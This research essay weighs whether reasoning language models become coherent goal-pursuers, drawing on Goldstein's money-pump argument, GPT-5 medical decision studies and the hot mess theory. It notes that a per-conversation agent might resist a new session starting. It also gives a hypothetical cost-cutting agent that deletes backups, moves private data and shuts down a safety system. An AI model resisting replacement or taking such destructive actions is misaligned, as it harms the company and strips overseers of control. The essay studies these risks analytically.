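Goldstein argues that language models can't become expected utility maximizers because they choose words by probability. His example involves two events, A and B, that can't both happen. A model gives weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to three coherent hypotheses about the right probabilities for these events.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
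| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most likely answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

If the model always gives its most likely answer, it gives 30% for A and 40% for B. It also gives 30% for "A or B", because two hypotheses with a combined weight of 0.6 both yield that answer. These answers allow a Dutch book. The model would pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A happens and $40 for a similar ticket on B, then sell a similar ticket on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the model loses $40.

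A person with the same uncertainty could avoid this by answering with the weighted averages, which are coherent because 21% and 25% add up to 46%. Sampling from the three hypotheses doesn't help the model, because it may use a different one for each question.

Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C and 0.2 to each of three others: B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. Rankings with a total weight of 0.6 put A above B, 0.6 put B above C, and 0.6 put C above A. If the model gives the more likely answer for each pair, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The same cycle can occur when voters compare three election candidates two at a time.

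Goldstein doesn't consider models that reason before answering, which could avoid this problem. A model could write out the three hypotheses and calculate 0.12 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.21. Once the sum is in its context, the next number is almost certain. If it did the same for the other two questions, its answers would be coherent, even though it still produced every word by prediction.

Goldstein accepts that a model could avoid his result if it were nearly certain of its answers. He doubts that training would produce such certainty, because human writing about probabilities is varied and training discourages extreme predictions. This argument is less convincing for the last line of a calculation, where usually only one continuation is correct.

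However, reasoning may only move the uncertainty to an earlier stage. If one session considers only the first hypothesis and another considers only the second and third, they may reach confident answers that conflict. Certainty also doesn't guarantee coherence, since GPT-OSS-120B was incoherent in Andrews and Sarkar's tests although its answers hardly varied between runs. Goldstein identifies one way a word predictor can become incoherent, but his argument doesn't show that a model that reasons must become incoherent.

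He also recognizes that a model can stay consistent within a single conversation, where its context includes its earlier answers. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have to be consistent across all conversations, from the agent of the context, which exists only within one. The agent of the context might resist someone starting a new conversation, because the next agent would run on the same weights but could develop different preferences.

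Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI system, and that shorter conversations might be safer because they give preferences less time to settle. Both ideas depend on keeping sessions separate. A system that kept a shared record of its trades could refuse the trade that would complete the cycle.

### What extra reasoning can test

Experiments that change a reasoning setting keep the weights fixed, so they are mainly evidence about whether a capable agent notices and repairs its own incoherence. They can't show whether developers or competition would remove that incoherence over several generations of models. They also can't show whether a coherent model would have goals, because Shah's objection applies however long the model thinks.

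Even as tests of repair, most of these experiments are indirect, because a model that chooses a gamble in one session and prices it in another never sees both answers together. A more direct test would show the model both answers, explain the conflict and ask whether it would change either one, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with their students. Repeating the questions in a fresh session could then show whether the repair had lasted.

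Researchers also need to distinguish consistency within a conversation, across separate conversations, and in action over a long task. A travel assistant might prefer cheap trains to fast flights throughout one conversation, then prefer fast flights in the next. Another might state the same preference in every conversation but, after 200 steps of planning a trip, book whichever ticket is easiest to find. Only consistency in action comes close to what people usually mean by pursuing a goal, and consistency within a single conversation doesn't guarantee it.

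### From stated beliefs to decisions

An expected utility maximizer acts on its beliefs, so its stated probabilities should explain its decisions. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. In one session, a model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it saw the same facts and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The study used 200 patients per problem, with five repetitions each, and included GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort.

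One test checks whether a model's decisions depend on information missing from its stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives each of two patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in the one who really has it. If this happens often, the decisions must reflect something that the probabilities leave out. The researchers trained a statistical program to predict a model's decisions from its stated probabilities. They then gave the program the patient's true condition as well and measured how much its predictions improved. If the model is a rational agent that reports its real beliefs, the predictions should not improve.

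The table shows the improvement for GPT-5. In the last two columns, the program also had the clinical facts from the prompt, which might affect decisions for other reasons.

| Problem | Minimal effort | High effort | Minimal, with clinical facts | High, with clinical facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.4% | 4.2% | 13.1% | 3.8% |
| Crying | 14.8% | 11.5% | 4.9% | 9.3% |
| Fever | 12.7% | 4.7% | 9.5% | 2.3% |
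| Diabetes | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

High effort brought GPT-5's decisions closer to its stated probabilities on all four problems. After the program accounted for the clinical facts, this advantage remained for heart disease and fever but reversed for crying. A separate test found some mismatch between beliefs and decisions for every model on every problem, including GPT-5 at high effort.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model was more likely to make a diagnosis when it stated a higher probability for it. At high effort, GPT-5 did not significantly violate this pattern on any problem. At minimal effort, it had some significant violations when choosing between deferring and ruling out a condition, in both the crying and fever problems. Specifying a different scoring rule in the prompt also changed its stated probabilities less at high effort, by an average of about 0.07 instead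 of 0.11.

This is some of the better evidence that more reasoning can make a model's actions and beliefs more consistent with each other across separate sessions. But high effort did not reliably help GPT-5 follow the law of total probability, so a model's decisions can fit its stated probabilities better even if those probabilities still conflict with each other. Passing the test for missing information also doesn't show that a model acts on beliefs, because a model that chose at random and reported random probabilities would pass too.

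### Do the decisions serve a fixed goal?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used the same kinds of medical problem to study what goals the models' decisions served. They looked for the penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions, given its stated probabilities.

For example, suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed case has a loss of 4 and deferring has a loss of 0.5. If the condition has a probability of 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so deferring is best. With these losses, a consistent agent rules out the condition below 12.5%, diagnoses it above 50% and defers in between.

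The table shows how often GPT-5's decisions matched the best choice. The first row uses the costs that GPT-5 said it would apply, and the others use costs inferred from its decisions.

| Costs and prompt | Minimal effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's own stated costs | 24.2% | 58.0% |
| Inferred costs, clinical facts only | 82.2% | 74.6% |
| Inferred costs, GPT-5's own probability added to the prompt | 86.9% | 100.0% |
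| Inferred costs, correct probability added to the prompt | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Inferred costs, prompt told GPT-5 which costs to use | 77.4% | 77.3% |

When the prompt contained only the clinical facts, GPT-5's decisions fitted a single set of costs less often at high effort than at minimal effort. When the prompt also contained the probability GPT-5 had given in a separate session, the fit at high effort was perfect. GPT-5 could evidently apply a consistent rule to a probability stated in the prompt, but it didn't reliably act on the same probability when it had to work it out again in a new session.

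The drop from 82.2% to 74.6% may not mean that high effort made GPT-5 less rational. A model that defers on every patient scores 100%, because a deferral cost of almost zero explains all its decisions. Several models deferred nearly every time on some problems, so a higher score can reflect less varied decisions. A perfect score when the model can see the probability is also weaker evidence than it seems, since a fixed cutoff such as "diagnose above 50%" would achieve it.

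A more serious problem for the idea of a fixed goal is that adding a probability to the prompt changed how heavily the models appeared to weigh different outcomes. They became more decisive, as if deferring carried a larger penalty. An expected utility maximizer might change its decision after learning a probability, but it would give missed cases and false alarms the same weight as before.

The researchers tested this by predicting how much the correct probabilities would reduce each model's losses if its costs stayed the same. These predictions correlated at −0.26 with the actual reductions. When the researchers let the costs change as well, the correlation rose to 0.75. The models' beliefs and preferences did not behave like parts that someone could change separately.

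More reasoning did make GPT-5 better at adopting goals from the user. When the researchers told it which costs to use, its inferred costs moved in the wrong direction in 25.0% of cases at minimal reasoning effort and 12.5% at high effort. Tak and colleagues similarly found that thinking models followed emotional roles more faithfully. More reasoning may therefore make a model better at pursuing the goal in its prompt without giving it a stable goal of its own. Such a model could still be dangerous, but the danger would depend more on who writes the prompt.

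### The hot mess theory and long tasks

Each decision in these medical tests stands alone, so the tests can't show whether a model would stick to a goal for hours. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the Hot Mess researchers, doubts that more capable systems will do so by default. According to his hot mess theory, the more intelligent an agent becomes, the harder it is to describe as pursuing a single goal. If so, the failures of advanced AI would look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

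On this reading, the finding that errors vary more in longer runs is mildly reassuring. If an agent fails in a different way each time, its copies are less likely to work towards the same harmful end. Sohl-Dickstein's view concerns what happens when capable systems fail, and doesn't imply that they will be bad at the tasks they were trained for.

Critics reply that long tasks already require the steadiness that agents lack according to the theory. An agent that spends a day repairing a large program has to remember its goal, recover from failed attempts and ignore distractions. Developers measure progress by the length of the tasks an agent can finish, so they are selecting for this ability. The AIs in a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a popular image of advanced AI, would need to work together on long projects to get anything useful done.

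The critics are right that success on long tasks is evidence of goal-directed behaviour. High error-incoherence can't count against this evidence, because on a pass-or-fail test it only means a high pass rate. But their reply doesn't show that the agent would pursue a goal nobody gave it just as steadily. The agent may follow the user's goal reliably for a whole day and still have no consistent aim when something goes wrong.

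The two sides also use "coherent" to mean different things. A company with 100,000 employees is harder to describe by a single goal than one with ten, partly because it has more goals, which needn't conflict. It may also waste more effort on internal disputes, as in Grace's example of the three chief executives. But the larger company can achieve far more, and may still have enough resources to beat a smaller, more efficient rival. Competition may therefore remove incoherence more slowly than the original argument suggests.

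Variation between runs is also weak evidence of how steady the agent is within a run. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its computing costs and runs it ten times. In one run, the agent spends hours finding and deleting backups. In another, it moves private data to a cheaper supplier, and in a third it shuts down a safety system. Its errors vary widely, so error-incoherence is high, but in each of these runs the agent steadily pursues a harmful plan. We would expect this if agency belongs to the context, as Goldstein suggests, because each run could have its own stable goal.

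Researchers could test whether an agent has a steady goal by interrupting it partway through a long task, blocking its current plan and offering an easy distraction. An agent with a steady goal should find another route to the same outcome. Running the test repeatedly at several reasoning settings, with the same weights, would show whether extra computation makes an agent more persistent within a run, more consistent between runs, or both.
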